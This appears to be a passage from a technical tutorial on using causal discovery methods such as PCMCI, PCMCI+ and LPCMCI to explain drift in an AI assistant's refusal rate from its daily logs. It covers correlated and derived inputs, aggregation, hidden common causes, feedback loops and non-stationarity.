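
R² is the share of an input's variance that a regression on all the other inputs explains. With two inputs whose correlation is ρ, R² is ρ², so the variance inflation factor (VIF), 1/(1 − R²), is 5.3 at a correlation of 0.9 and 50 at 0.99. The number of observations needed to detect a weak effect grows almost in proportion to the VIF.

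Ruiz and colleagues expect PCMCI+ with partial correlation to be reliable when the VIF is below 10. They recommend regularisation, a penalty that steadies the estimates, for VIFs from 10 to 100. For VIFs from 100 to 10,000, they recommend a pseudo-inverse, which lets the calculation finish when ordinary matrix inversion fails. Above that, they suggest considering other methods. They derived these ranges from the general properties of the estimators, not from tests of PCMCI+ at each level.

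The VIF bands mainly indicate numerical stability. A VIF of 9 counts as reliable, yet detecting a weak link then takes about nine times as much data as it would if the input were uncorrelated with the others. When two inputs are nearly identical, a pseudo-inverse still returns an answer, but the data contain too little information to show which input matters.

Measurement error makes the problem of near-copies worse, and more data does not help. Suppose refusals depend on the average number of tokens per prompt, with a coefficient of 0.5, and characters have no effect of their own. The true token count has variance 1. The team estimates it from a small sample of prompts, which adds error with variance 0.1, but counts the characters in every prompt. The character count, suitably scaled, differs from the true token count by an amount with variance 0.02. Even with unlimited data, a regression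 on both series will give characters a coefficient of 0.41 and tokens 0.08, because the character count tracks the true token count more closely than the team's token estimate does.

Runge describes the same problem for common causes. If a common cause is measured with too much error, conditioning on it no longer removes the association between its effects, and a false link appears.

### Inputs computed from other inputs

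Deployed systems log many features that their pipelines compute from other features. Conditioning on those other features also fixes the computed feature, so no variation remains for testing its effect.

*Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) gives an example in which X causes C and C causes Y, but C is a noiseless function of X. Once X is fixed, C cannot vary, so C and Y are independent given X. Because X affects Y only through C, X and Y are also independent given C. The PC algorithm therefore removes the X–Y and C–Y links, and Y appears to have no cause.

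A tutorial for TIGRAMITE runs PCMCI on a similar system. With S for the source, D for the derived feature and Y for the output, the system is:

```
D(t) = 0.4 S(t−1)                          (no noise)
Y(t) = 0.3 S(t−2) + 0.7 D(t−1) + noise
```

Over 500 time steps, S(t−2) and D(t−1) each had a correlation of 0.50 with Y(t). The first stage tested each while holding the other fixed, found no dependence, and dropped both. The MCI stage restored only the arrow from S. It conditions on the parents of the cause, and D's only parent is S, so it tested D with S held fixed. The restored arrow therefore combines S's direct effect on Y with its effect through D.

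The same run produced two false arrows from D's past values to its present value, with partial correlations of 0.71 and 0.49. Because S fully determines D, only rounding error can have remained after conditioning, and the test calculated the correlations from that error.

The order of tests can also matter. PCMCI drops candidates only at the end of each round. If it dropped each candidate as soon as that candidate failed a test, it would lose whichever of S and D it tested first and keep the other, so the order of the columns in the data would determine which team was blamed.

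Timing also matters because an original with the same timestamp as its copy is not a lagged parent of the copy, so the MCI stage does not hold it fixed for that reason. If the first stage drops both, the MCI stage can then draw arrows from both. This may explain a milder result in *Decomposing causality into its synergistic, unique, and redundant components* (Martínez-Sánchez, Arranz and Lozano-Durán, 2024). When two identical series drove a third, PCMCI's links into the third were consistent with the true system, but its output did not show that the two causes were the same variable.

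Some derived features depend on several sources at once. A seven-day rolling mean is determined by all seven daily values, so its link to the output disappears only if the conditioning set contains enough of them. A ratio depends on both its numerator and its denominator, and because the dependence is nonlinear, a linear test may leave some variation in the ratio that looks like new information. The dependence among shares that add up to 100 percent is easy to overlook because pairwise correlations can be weak. If ten language shares vary about equally, each pair correlates at only about −0.11, but any nine of them determine the tenth, so the VIF is infinite.

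Runge and colleagues simulated chaotic systems in which the past fully determined every series. In these systems, PCMCI found fewer true links than convergent cross mapping, a method designed for deterministic dynamics. When they added a little noise at each step, PCMCI's detection rate rose strongly and exceeded that of convergent cross mapping, which also produced very high rates of false links in some cases.

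Whether the erased arrow matters depends on what the operator can change. Runge suggests that a variable fully determined by another arguably should not count as a separate cause, and that the causal model can be rewritten without it. This makes sense for a climate record. In software, though, an engineer can often edit the code that computes a feature without changing the input it is computed from. The feature then has its own effect, and the operator has to rerun the deployed model with the feature altered to find it, because the logs cannot show it.

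*Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (2021) surveys several ways to handle deterministic relations. In 1996, Scheines and colleagues looked for the smaller graph that remains after removing every variable that others determine. In 2006, Luo added rules to the independence tests to detect these variables. In 2014, Mabrouk and colleagues detected them with conditional entropy, which measures the uncertainty left in one variable once others are known. It is zero for a discrete variable that the others determine.

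In 2012, Lemeire and colleagues addressed a broader problem by adding tests for what they call information equivalence to the PC algorithm. Two variables are information equivalent with respect to a third if knowing either one is as good as knowing the other for predicting the third. A copy is the obvious case, but the definition also covers pairs that are not exact functions of each other.

According to the survey, all these methods can still leave several graphs that fit the data equally well, and all assume that every common cause has been recorded. Much of the work in several of them is detecting determinism, which an operator can usually do by reading the pipeline's code.

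### Effects that cancel or appear only in combination

Exact determinism violates faithfulness. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) describes how cancelling paths and exclusive-or relations can also leave a real link undetected.

For an example of cancellation, suppose long prompts give the assistant more context, so it refuses them less often. But a router sends more long prompts to a stricter model, which refuses more. Let X be the share of long prompts, Z the share of traffic that goes to the stricter model, and Y the refusal rate:

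```
X → Z   +0.5
Z → Y   +0.8
X → Y   −0.4

total effect of X on Y  =  0.5 × 0.8 − 0.4  =  0
```

*Since Faithfulness Fails* (2025) derives the general rule for linear systems like this. If X has variance 1, its covariance with Y is the direct coefficient plus the product of the coefficients along the indirect route.

PCMCI's first stage drops X but keeps Z, so the MCI stage can recover X, as it can in the example from Runge. If X and all the noise terms have variance 1 and each arrow represents a lag of one time step, the formula for correlated inputs applies with ρ² = 0.2 and gives a partial correlation of −0.34. About 70 independent observations would usually be enough to detect it.

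The TIGRAMITE tutorial simulates 500 time steps of that example, and the MCI stage recovers the direct link with a partial correlation of −0.37. But the tutorial warns that recovery is not guaranteed, especially in small samples. The test must condition on the intermediate variable to recover the link, so it cannot find X if nobody logs which model the router chose.

For some purposes the missing arrow would do little harm, because changing the share of long prompts does not change the average refusal rate as long as both routes stay as they are. But if someone retunes the stricter model and the coefficient from Z to Y falls from 0.8 to 0.6, X will have a total effect of −0.1 on Y, even though the analysis had ruled it out.

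*Since Faithfulness Fails* also describes a cancellation caused by conditioning. Suppose X₁ causes X₂, and both cause X₃. X₃ is then a collider, and conditioning on it creates an association between X₁ and X₂ that can exactly offset the real effect of X₁ on X₂. PCMCI avoids this when all links are lagged, because it never conditions on anything later than the effect it is testing.

In *TCD-Arena*, Stein, Penzel and colleagues (2026) simulated lagged cancellation at increasing levels of severity, as one of 33 violations of the usual assumptions. Averaged over all 33 violations, PCMCI was among the less robust of the ten methods they compared, but this average is little evidence of how well it handles cancellation in particular.

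An exclusive-or relation is harder for PCMCI. Suppose the team alternates between two index formats and two prompt templates, and the assistant refuses more often when they do not match:

| | Old template | New template |
|---|---|---|
| Old index format | 4% | 8% |
| New index format | 8% | 4% |

If the team sets the index format and the template independently and uses each version on half the days, the average refusal rate is 6 percent for either format and either template. The first stage finds no association and drops both settings. The MCI stage tests each setting again but doesn't condition on the other, so it misses both links too. Conditioning on the whole past would include the other setting, but ParCorr would still find nothing, because changing the index format raises the refusal rate by 4 points under one template and lowers it by 4 under the other, and these effects average to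 zero. Finding the links would require both full conditioning and a general test such as CMI.

Runge calls exact cases like this rather pathological. If the team used the new template on only 30 percent of days, the average would be 5.2 percent with the old index format and 6.8 percent with the new one, so the format would show an association. Weaker combinations are more plausible, such as a filter that matters only for prompts in certain languages. A method could search for these by testing groups of causes, but Runge points out that the number of groups grows very quickly. Thirty inputs contain 435 pairs and 4,060 triples.

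If engineers suspect a particular combination, it is much easier to log it directly as a derived feature. A series recording whether the format and template match would be strongly associated with refusals, so the first stage would keep it.

### Why one ranking of inputs is not enough

Copies and exclusive-or relations are opposite extremes. With copies, either input contains everything that the other could reveal about the output. In the exclusive-or case, neither reveals anything without the other. Martínez-Sánchez and colleagues call these redundant and synergistic causality, and their method, SURD, measures both. For two inputs, it splits the information that they provide about the output's next value as follows:

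```
information from both inputs  =  redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic
```

Redundant information is available from either input, unique information from only one, and synergistic information only from the two together. SURD also estimates a "causality leak", the uncertainty about the output that remains after accounting for the observed inputs, which it attributes to unobserved variables.

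This decomposition explains why analysts can rank the same inputs so differently. The plain association between X₁ and the output measures the redundant and unique parts. The association that remains once X₂ is fixed measures the unique and synergistic parts. Suppose the output is noiseless and every variable is a fair coin flip, worth one bit:

| System | Each input alone (X₁, X₂) | Each input given the other (X₁, X₂) |
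|---|---|---|
| X₂ is a copy of X₁, and Y equals both | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Y equals X₁, and X₂ is unrelated | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Y is the exclusive-or of X₁ and X₂ | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Ranking by correlation and ranking by full conditioning agree only in the middle row. Correlation puts both copies at the top and both halves of the exclusive-or at the bottom, and full conditioning does the reverse. PCMCI computes MCI values by conditioning only on the parents it selected in its first stage, so a ranking by MCI depends partly on that selection. In the exclusive-or case, the MCI values would be zero.

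Ordinary correlated inputs show the same effect in a milder form. Take two inputs with coefficients of 0.2, noise with variance 1, and a correlation of 0.9. Each input explains 12.5 percent of the output's variance by itself but adds only 0.7 percent when the other is already included. Together they explain 13.2 percent. Reporting all three figures takes little extra work. An analyst who reported only the 0.7 percent would dismiss both inputs, and one who reported only the 12.5 percent might count the same influence twice.

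Martínez-Sánchez and colleagues tested SURD against other methods on simulated systems with synergistic or redundant inputs. When two inputs acted jointly on a third series, PCMCI detected both links but could not label them as synergistic, while conditional Granger causality missed both. When the two inputs were identical, SURD assigned most of their influence to redundancy, and conditional Granger causality again found no links between different variables.

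SURD still leaves some arbitrary choices. In the test with identical inputs, it also found a synergistic contribution involving one of the copies, and assigned none to the other to avoid counting the contribution twice. The number of terms is a bigger obstacle for an operator. Seven inputs form 120 groups of two or more, each with a possible redundant and a possible synergistic contribution, and 61 days of logs are hardly enough data to distinguish them all.

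### Merging, removing and reporting inputs

Merging inputs into groups works well when the inputs are redundant, because the data can clearly show a combined effect even when they can't separate the individual ones. Suppose the two correlated inputs from the last example are language mix and the share of new customers, and the operator has 200 independent observations. The standard error of each coefficient is 0.16, so a true effect of 0.2 for each input is hard to distinguish from zero. The estimation errors largely cancel when the coefficients are added, so the effect of raising both inputs together is 0.4 with a standard error of only 0.07.

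*Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) gives a theoretical reason for working with groups of variables. Nearly identical variables within a group, such as temperatures at neighbouring points on a map, may violate faithfulness even when the links between groups satisfy it. A causal graph of the groups can therefore be correct even when a graph of the individual variables is wrong.

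The test should treat a group's members jointly rather than average them. If one member raises refusals and another lowers them by the same amount, the average will show no effect. Groups are also more useful when a team can act on them. "Customer mix" is useful if one team is responsible for acquiring customers, but a group that combines index age with prompt length only because they happened to rise together is not.

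The easiest way to handle exact determinism is to remove derived features, which the TIGRAMITE tutorial recommends for copies. An arrow from the source then represents both the source and everything the pipeline computes from it. But the computation may change. If someone shortens a rolling mean from 30 days to 7, the derived feature shifts although its source does not, and an analysis without that feature cannot trace the drift to it. A separate check that each derived feature still matches its formula would catch this.

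Principal components replace correlated inputs with uncorrelated combinations. These are useful for prediction, or as conditions when nobody needs to attribute anything to them, but they are a poor guide to what to fix. For two inputs, X and Z, with a correlation of 0.9, the components are essentially their sum and their difference, which contain 95 and 5 percent of the variance. If only X affects the output, the output still depends on both components. With the same effect of 0.2, the analyst would need about 210 independent observations to detect the effect of the sum and 3,900 to detect that of the difference. Analysts often discard small components, but here the small one contains the only evidence that separates X from Z. Components also change when recalculated on new data, which makes it harder to compare periods.

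It is often better to report a set of candidate inputs than a single one. An analyst can rerun PCMCI on resampled blocks of days and check whether the arrow into refusals always starts from the same input. If it starts from language mix in some runs and from the share of new customers in others, the analyst should report that at least one of them probably affects refusals, give their joint effect, and leave open how that effect divides between them. The operator can then see which experiment to run next.

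However, resampling cannot expose an input that exactly copies another. The algorithm may choose the same member of the pair in every run because of column order or rounding, so the arrow will look stable. The analyst therefore needs to check the code for derived features before running the algorithm.

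## What can be recovered when causes act within one time step or go unrecorded?

The original PCMCI assumes that every cause comes at least one recorded step before its effect. Logs from deployed models usually break this assumption. The assistant in the refusal example answers within seconds, but its log has one row per day, so a prompt and the refusal it triggers fall in the same row. *seq2cause* (2026), a method for finding causes in sequences of events, attributes apparent simultaneity to coarse time steps, limited logging resolution and batching.

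Shorter time steps would not help much here. To show the delay between a prompt and a refusal, each row of the log would have to cover only a second or so, and most rows would then contain too few prompts to give a meaningful refusal rate.

PCMCI+ allows causal links within a time step, and LPCMCI also allows unrecorded common causes. Both often leave the direction of some links undetermined, but knowledge of the pipeline can resolve many of these.

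### How totals hide a delay

Suppose an input X affects the output Y exactly one hour later:

```
Y(hour) = X(hour − 1) + noise
```

X is independent from hour to hour, and both X and the noise have variance 1. If the team totals both series over a day, 23 of the day's 24 values of X affect Y on the same day. Only the last one affects Y on the next day. The correlations change accordingly:

| Length of a step | X and Y in the same step | X and Y one step later |
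|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0 | 0.71 |
| 2 hours | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 6 hours | 0.59 | 0.12 |
| 24 hours | 0.68 | 0.03 |

PCMCI tests only the last column. With daily totals, it would need about 9,000 days to detect the link reliably.

If the input carries over from day to day, PCMCI does find something, but at the wrong lag. Let L be language mix and R the refusal rate:

```
L(t) = 0.6 L(t−1) + noise
R(t) = 0.5 L(t) + noise
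```

With all noise variances equal to 1, the MCI value for yesterday's language mix and today's refusals is 0.26, so PCMCI draws an arrow with a lag of one day. Yesterday's mix does affect today's refusals, but only through today's mix. An operator who took the lag literally would expect a change in the mix to affect refusals a day later, when it actually affects them the same day.

Totals can still preserve the pattern of who affects whom. Gong, Zhang and colleagues, in *Causal Discovery from Temporally Aggregated Time Series*, show that for linear systems a lagged model turns into a same-step model with the same coefficients as the window grows:

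```
short steps:    x(t) = A x(t−1) + noise
long windows:   x    = A x      + noise
```

Here x is the list of all the series and A is the table of coefficients between them. The long-window data do not show how much each series depends on its own past. If each unit of X adds 0.1 to Y at each short step and Y keeps 0.8 of its previous value, the estimated same-step coefficient is 0.1/(1 − 0.8), or 0.5. This is the eventual effect on Y of raising X by one unit and keeping it there, which may be more useful than the per-step 0.1 to an operator comparing two months.

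### How totals and snapshots create false links

Totals can also make a one-way influence look like feedback. *The Granularity Paradox* (2026) credits this result to a 1976 paper by Tiao and Wei. For example, suppose Y is the mean score that human reviewers give the assistant's answers, and the reviewers work half a day behind. In half-day steps, X keeps 0.8 of its previous value and has variance 1, and Y(t) equals X(t−1) plus noise with variance 0.1. The scores have no effect on X.

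After daily totalling, yesterday's scores help to predict today's X, with a partial correlation of −0.18 even after controlling for the previous two days' totals of X and the scores from the day before yesterday. This happens because the part of X that came late yesterday carries over to today, and yesterday's total doesn't show how large that part was. Because the reviewers lag behind, high scores are a sign that more of X came early. With about eight months of daily logs, PCMCI would usually draw a false arrow from the scores to X.

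Curved relationships cause a different problem. *On the Recoverability of Causal Relations from Temporally Aggregated I.I.D. Data* (Fan, Gong and Zhang, 2024) proves that totals preserve the independence pattern of a collider but not always that of a chain or a common cause. Suppose the non-English share varies through the day, and prompt length and refusals both rise with its square. A steady share of 25 percent gives a mean square of 625. A day with half its hours at 5 percent and half at 45 percent has the same average share but a mean square of 1,025, so it has longer prompts and more refusals. Prompt length and refusals therefore stay associated after the analyst controls for the average share, and PCMCI+ would link them.

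Logging the daily mean of the squared share would fix this. A more flexible independence test would not, because the daily average has discarded the relevant information. The problem also disappears if either of the two relationships is linear, since Fan and colleagues show that partial linearity is enough for chains and common causes.

Averaging over prompts raises the same issue as averaging over hours. *On the Recoverability of Causal Relations from Bulk Gene Expression Data* (2026) studies averages over many samples and concludes that only linear relationships combined with linear summaries, such as sums and means, guarantee consistency. A median is not linear, so a team that logs median prompt length loses the guarantee even if every relationship is linear.

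Some logged variables are snapshots rather than totals, such as a configuration file that someone saves once a week. Suppose A affects B a day later, B affects Y a day after that, and none of the three depends on its own past values. A log that records only every second day will show A affecting Y, and B will look unrelated to both.

Causal relations at the finer time scale can sometimes be recovered. For linear systems, Gong and colleagues prove that the original coefficients are identifiable from totals if the window length is known, the noise is non-Gaussian and some technical conditions hold. For windows longer than about six original steps, they recommend the long-window approximation. For snapshots, *RnR* (2025) describes methods that work even when the number of skipped steps is unknown.

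Finer logs can make the results worse if the analyst leaves the maximum lag unchanged. Butler, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Chronological Causal Discovery with Signal Processing*, simulated an input that affected an output about 50 steps later. A Granger test with a maximum lag of five steps worked best when they kept between one step in 10 and one in 50, which put the delay between one and five recorded steps. With finer data, the delay exceeded the maximum lag. An operator who switches from daily to hourly logs therefore has to raise the maximum lag from 7 steps to 168 to cover the same week.

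### How PCMCI+ handles same-step links

Runge introduced PCMCI+ in *Discovering contemporaneous and lagged causal relations in autocorrelated nonlinear time series datasets*. It handles lagged and same-step links in separate phases because conditioning carries different risks in each case. Conditioning on earlier variables is fairly safe when every common cause is logged. Conditioning on a variable from the same step may create a false association, because that variable could be a collider.

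The first phase resembles PCMCI's selection of likely parents and considers only earlier values. For each variable, it should end with the lagged parents of that variable and of its same-step causes. In the language example, it keeps L(t−1) as a candidate for R(t), because L(t−1) affects L(t), which affects R(t).

The second phase adds a link without a direction between every pair of variables in the same step. It then tests each remaining link, lagged or not:

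```
X(t−τ) ⫫ Y(t)  |  S,  B(Y(t)) without X(t−τ),  B(X(t−τ))
```

B stands for the lagged variables from the first phase, and S is a set of same-step neighbours. PCMCI+ tries different sets S, starting with the empty set, and removes the link if any of them makes the pair independent. In the example, conditioning on L(t) removes the arrow from L(t−1) to R(t). The same-day link between L and R remains, with an MCI value of 0.45.

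The last phase gives directions to the same-step links. Time order settles lagged ones automatically. For the rest, PCMCI+ uses rules from the PC algorithm, where a dash is a link without a direction:

| Pattern | Conclusion | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A – B – C or A → B – C, with A and C unlinked and independent without fixing B | A → B ← C | Only a collider behaves this way |
| A → B – C, with A and C unlinked and independent only when B is fixed | B → C | C → B would make B a collider |
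| A → B → C and A – C | A → C | C → A would close a cycle |
| A – B → D, A – C → D and A – D, with B and C unlinked | A → D | D → A would force a cycle, or a collider at A that the first rule would have found |

In the first two rows, A may be an earlier value, so carry-over from one day to the next can help show which way an arrow runs. In the pattern L(t−1) → L(t) – R(t), yesterday's language mix is associated with today's refusals, and fixing today's mix removes the association, so the arrow runs from L(t) to R(t). If refusals had instead driven language mix, yesterday's mix would have been unrelated to today's refusals until a test fixed today's mix.

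### Why some arrows stay undirected

Suppose neither L nor R carries over from one day to the next, and nothing else affects them. Independence tests can then find only that L and R are associated on the same day. L → R and R → L predict this equally well, so PCMCI+ returns the undirected link L – R, and more data would not settle the direction. PCMCI+ draws an arrow only if it appears in every graph that the data support.

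Methods that use the shape of the noise can sometimes find a link's direction. In a linear system with non-Gaussian noise, regressing the effect on the cause leaves a residual that is independent of the cause, but regressing the cause on the effect leaves a residual that still depends on the effect. LiNGAM, a family of methods based on this asymmetry, can give a direction even to an isolated link. But the summing over a time window that produces a same-step link also weakens the asymmetry, because sums of many independent terms approach a Gaussian distribution. Fan and colleagues find that the asymmetry fades quickly as the window grows.

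With limited data, tests can also contradict each other. A pair may be independent given one set that contains B and given another that does not. Under the majority rule, PCMCI+ follows the more common result and leaves ties undirected. If two patterns imply opposite arrows for the same link, it marks the link as conflicting.

Runge tested PCMCI+ on simulated linear systems with five series, 500 steps and strong carry-over. At a significance level of 0.01, it found 87 percent of the same-step links. Of the same-step links it drew, 84 percent had the right orientation, counting those it correctly left undirected. These figures come from an October 2026 rerun, after Runge corrected a stopping rule in the first phase that could leave unnecessary variables among the conditions. The correction barely changed the results. The refusal example has only 61 daily steps, so its link directions would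 be much less reliable.

### Directions that the pipeline settles

An operator often knows the direction of a causal link when it can't be determined from the data. The age of a retrieval index can affect an answer, but the answer can't change the age of the index used to produce it. Similarly, the model version affects refusals, but refusals can change the version on the same day only if the team uses automatic rollback.

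One known direction can settle others. Suppose PCMCI+ returns this pattern, where response time and refusals are unlinked once conversation length is fixed:

```
response time – conversation length – refusals
```

If the engineers know that slow responses shorten conversations and that the reverse effect is negligible, they can orient the left link from response time to conversation length. The second rule in the table then orients the other link from conversation length to refusals. Without what the engineers know, both links could have stayed undirected.

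Clock times can also help determine the direction of a same-day link. Jiang and Shimizu (2023), in *Linkages among the Foreign Exchange, Stock, and Bond Markets*, describe an earlier finding that Japanese share prices influenced American ones on the same date, while American prices influenced Japanese ones a day later. This matches the order of trading, since Japan trades first on each date. In the same way, if the index rebuild always finishes at 2 a.m., nearly all of that day's refusals come after it, so a same-day link can hardly run from refusals to the rebuild.

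Within a single request, a model always computes its features before its prediction, but a daily average mixes thousands of requests. Refusals in the morning can change what customers type in the afternoon. The order within a request therefore determines the causal direction between two daily series only if the output cannot affect the feature within the same day.

### When a common cause is missing from the log

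Suppose the company regularly launches products, and nobody logs the publicity. A launch brings in more prompts and more new customers. It also raises the refusal rate, because people ask about features that the index does not cover yet. Let U be the unrecorded publicity, V the number of prompts, N the share of new customers and R the refusal rate:

```
V(t) = 0.5 V(t−1) + U(t) + noise
N(t) = 0.5 N(t−1) + U(t) + noise
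R(t) = 0.5 R(t−1) + U(t) + noise
```

Each burst of publicity lasts one day, and U and all the noise terms have variance 1. V, N and R have no effect on one another, but each pair still has a correlation of 0.5 after conditioning on yesterday's values. Also conditioning on the third variable lowers the correlation only to 0.33, because that variable is a noisy measure of the publicity. PCMCI+ therefore links all three variables.

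The orientation rules give contradictory directions for the link between today's volume and today's refusals. Yesterday's volume is independent of today's refusals given yesterday's refusals, but becomes dependent if we also condition on today's volume. Today's volume therefore looks like a collider, which implies an arrow from refusals to volume. The same argument starting from yesterday's refusals makes today's refusals look like a collider, which implies an arrow from volume to refusals. PCMCI+ assumes that every common cause is in the log, so it can only report a conflict.

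*High-recall causal discovery for autocorrelated time series with latent confounders* (Gerhardus and Runge, 2020) introduced LPCMCI for such cases. LPCMCI marks each end of a link separately, and an arrowhead at a variable means that this variable does not cause the one at the other end. Here LPCMCI returns V ↔ R, which means that neither variable causes the other and they share an unrecorded cause. It returns the same kind of link for the other two pairs.

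Finding such links takes more than adding edge types to PCMCI+. When some causes are unrecorded, even an earlier variable can be a collider, so conditioning on it may create an association. Older methods such as SVAR-FCI search through many small conditioning sets, some of which leave so much autocorrelation in the data that a real link looks insignificant. LPCMCI alternates between removing links and working out their directions. It stops conditioning on variables it has ruled out as causes of either end of a link, and always conditions on the parents it has already found. It then starts again with those parents and repeats this for a chosen number of preliminary rounds.

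### Reading LPCMCI's edges

A plain end, or tail, at a variable means that it causes the variable at the other end, directly or through others. A circle means that the data allow either a tail or an arrowhead.

| Edge | What it means |
|---|---|
| X → Y | X causes Y, and Y does not cause X |
| X ↔ Y | Neither causes the other, and an unrecorded cause affects both |
| X o→ Y | Y does not cause X; X may cause Y, or they may only share an unrecorded cause |
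| X o–o Y | Same-step link with nothing settled about its direction or about unrecorded causes |
| no edge | Neither has a direct effect on the other |

If Y is later than X, a lagged link between them always has an arrowhead at Y, because an effect cannot precede its cause. Only the mark at X is then uncertain, and carry-over can show whether it is a tail. For example, if index age two days ago becomes unrelated to today's refusals once yesterday's age is held fixed, yesterday's age must be a cause of refusals and not just a sign of something else.

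An arrow X → R into the output means that changing X can change R, even if the log is incomplete. The effect may be indirect, passing through unrecorded variables. X and R may also share an unrecorded cause, so a regression of R on X may still give the wrong effect size. If the edge is X ↔ R, the operator can expect no change in refusals from changing X. If it is X o→ R, the operator cannot tell from the logs whether changing X would affect R, and an experiment would be the natural next step.

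These readings still require faithfulness, causal stationarity and reliable tests. They also assume no selection, meaning that whether an event enters the log does not depend on the variables under study. A log of only the conversations that customers chose to rate could easily violate this assumption.

The edges LPCMCI finds also depend on the maximum lag. The method treats anything older than the window as unrecorded, so a longer window can remove an edge even if every test is correct. Gerhardus and Runge therefore describe the maximum lag more as an analysis choice than as a setting to tune. An operator should report it with the graph.

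The launch example is easy because the publicity lasts one day. If the publicity fades over several weeks, conditioning on the recorded variables cannot make volume on one day independent of refusals on a later day. With enough data, LPCMCI would then return an edge between the two at every lag up to the maximum. A single launch is even harder to handle because it happens once instead of following a stable pattern, so it requires methods that use time to represent the missing cause.

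Gerhardus and Runge also applied LPCMCI to three years of daily flows in three Bavarian rivers. Water from the Iller reaches the measuring station on the Danube within about a day, so they expected a same-day arrow from the Iller to the Danube. The Isar joins the Danube further downstream, so only the weather should link its flow to the flows at the other two stations.

With one to four preliminary rounds, LPCMCI found the correct arrow from the Iller to the Danube. It always linked the Iller and the Isar with ↔, as expected from shared weather. But with three or four rounds it also drew a false arrow from the Isar to the Danube. At a looser significance level, the false arrow appeared with one or two rounds as well. This kind of error would hurt an operator most, because an input that only shares a cause with the model's behaviour would seem worth fixing. Heavy rain probably also violated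 the stationarity assumption, and product launches could do the same in traffic logs.

In simulations where 30 percent of the series were hidden, LPCMCI recovered many more links and directions than SVAR-FCI when carry-over was strong. With discrete variables, it lost this advantage and did worse with more preliminary rounds, which matters for logs with categories such as model version. Reiser (2022), in *Causal discovery for time series with latent confounders*, found that LPCMCI did much better than random guessing but was far from optimal, and was weakest on lagged links between different series. LPCMCI seems most useful as a check on PCMCI+. If an arrow into refusals becomes ↔ or o→ when the analyst allows for unrecorded causes, the operator should not act on it without further evidence.

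### When outputs change later inputs

Customers who get a refusal may write a longer prompt the next day. Refusals then affect prompt length, and if longer prompts also lead to more refusals, the two form a loop. A time series graph can represent this without a cycle, because each day has its own nodes:

```
length(Mon) → refusals(Mon) → length(Tue) → refusals(Tue)
```

The arrows between length and refusals would go both ways only in a summary graph, which has one node per series. PCMCI+ can handle this system, but methods that require a summary graph without cycles cannot. Runge includes such a pair in a simulated example, with a same-step arrow in one direction and a lagged arrow in the other.

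With feedback, the effect along a single arrow understates the total effect. Suppose one extra unit of prompt length raises refusals by 0.5 on the same day, and one extra unit of refusals raises the next day's prompt length by 0.4. If an outside event makes prompts one unit longer for a day, refusals are 0.5 higher that day, 0.1 higher the next and 0.02 higher the day after. Summed over all days, the increase is 0.625, a quarter more than the direct effect.

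Retraining creates a slower feedback loop. If the team retrains the model every three months on its logged conversations, today's refusals can affect the model's behaviour next quarter. An analysis with a maximum lag of seven days cannot find that link, and raising the maximum to 90 days would help little because a year of logs would contain only four retrainings. It would be more practical to log what went into each training set, such as its share of refusals, and treat this as an upstream input.

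The hardest loops close within one time step. Most customers rephrase within a minute, so in daily data length and refusals affect each other on the same day:

```
length(t)   = 0.4 length(t−1)   + 0.4 refusals(t) + noise
refusals(t) = 0.4 refusals(t−1) + 0.5 length(t)   + noise
```

PCMCI+ and LPCMCI assume that same-step links contain no cycles. In this system, yesterday's length has no direct effect on today's refusals, but the two remain dependent whichever other variables we condition on. If the noise variances are equal, regressing today's refusals on yesterday's length and yesterday's refusals gives yesterday's length a coefficient of 0.25. Adding today's length to the regression changes that coefficient to −0.14, because today's length is partly an effect of today's refusals.

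PCMCI+ therefore draws a false arrow from yesterday's length to today's refusals, and another from yesterday's refusals to today's length. Three of its four orientation rules need a pair of variables with no link between them, and here every relevant pair is linked. The remaining rule, which prevents cycles, needs at least three variables from the same day, and this system has only two. As a result, the same-day link stays undirected even with unlimited data.

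Forcing the causal direction makes the estimate worse. Because the assistant reads a prompt before it refuses, an operator might assume that effects within the same day run only from prompt length to refusals. Regressing today's refusals on today's prompt length and yesterday's values of both then gives today's length a coefficient of 0.78 instead of 0.5. The extra 0.28 comes from customers' reactions to refusals, which the regression includes in the model's response to length.

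In principle, non-Gaussian noise can help to recover the loop. Gong and colleagues cite a result for loops that do not overlap: several sets of coefficients fit the data equally well, but only one is the most stable. The operator would have to assume that the real system is the most stable one, and the noise would have to remain sufficiently non-Gaussian after daily averaging.

Changing what the log records is easier. The first prompt in a conversation cannot be a reaction to a refusal later in that conversation, so the team can remove most of the same-day loop by logging the length of first prompts separately from that of follow-ups and measuring refusals on first prompts only. Some customers will still start a new conversation after a refusal, so the team should also flag customers who have already had a refusal that day.

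## Can a method that assumes stability explain a change?

PCMCI estimates each link from all the recorded time steps at once, as if one fixed system had produced them. An operator who asks about drift suspects that the system changed. If only the inputs changed and the rule that turns them into refusals stayed the same, PCMCI can still use the whole log. If the rule itself changed, PCMCI pools data from two different systems, and the links it estimates may not describe either one.

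### Which drift is compatible with pooling

Causal stationarity limits the changes a method can explain, because it allows levels to move only while the mechanisms stay the same. *Large Causal Models for Temporal Causal Discovery* (2026) defines it separately from the ordinary stationarity of a series, but the two are easy to confuse. *Discovering Mixtures of Structural Causal Models from Time Series Data* (2023) paraphrases causal stationarity as meaning that the resulting series is stationary, but the random walk that Butler and colleagues describe is causally stationary and still produces a non-stationary series.

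In the refusal example without index age, suppose that the non-English share varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 2 points around its monthly average. If the assistant keeps its March rule in April, each point of non-English traffic adds 0.10 points to the refusal rate in both months. The rise from 20 to 30 percent then helps, because it increases the variance of the non-English share over the two months from 4 to 29, which makes the estimate of the effect about 2.7 times as precise. Multiplying the effect by the ten-point rise gives the drift, a one-point increase in the refusal rate.

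Now let the new version raise the effect to 0.15 in April, and suppose nobody logs the version. The pooled estimate is not between 0.10 and 0.15, as one might expect:

```
within the months:    average slope = 0.125,   variance of language mix = 4
between the months:   slope = 2.5/10 = 0.25,   variance of language mix = 25

pooled slope  =  (4 × 0.125 + 25 × 0.25) / 29  =  0.23
```

The refusal rate rose by 2.5 points between the months while language mix rose by 10 points, which suggests a slope of 0.25 for refusals on language mix. This difference between the months accounts for most of the variation in the pooled data, so the regression attributes the new version's effect to language mix.

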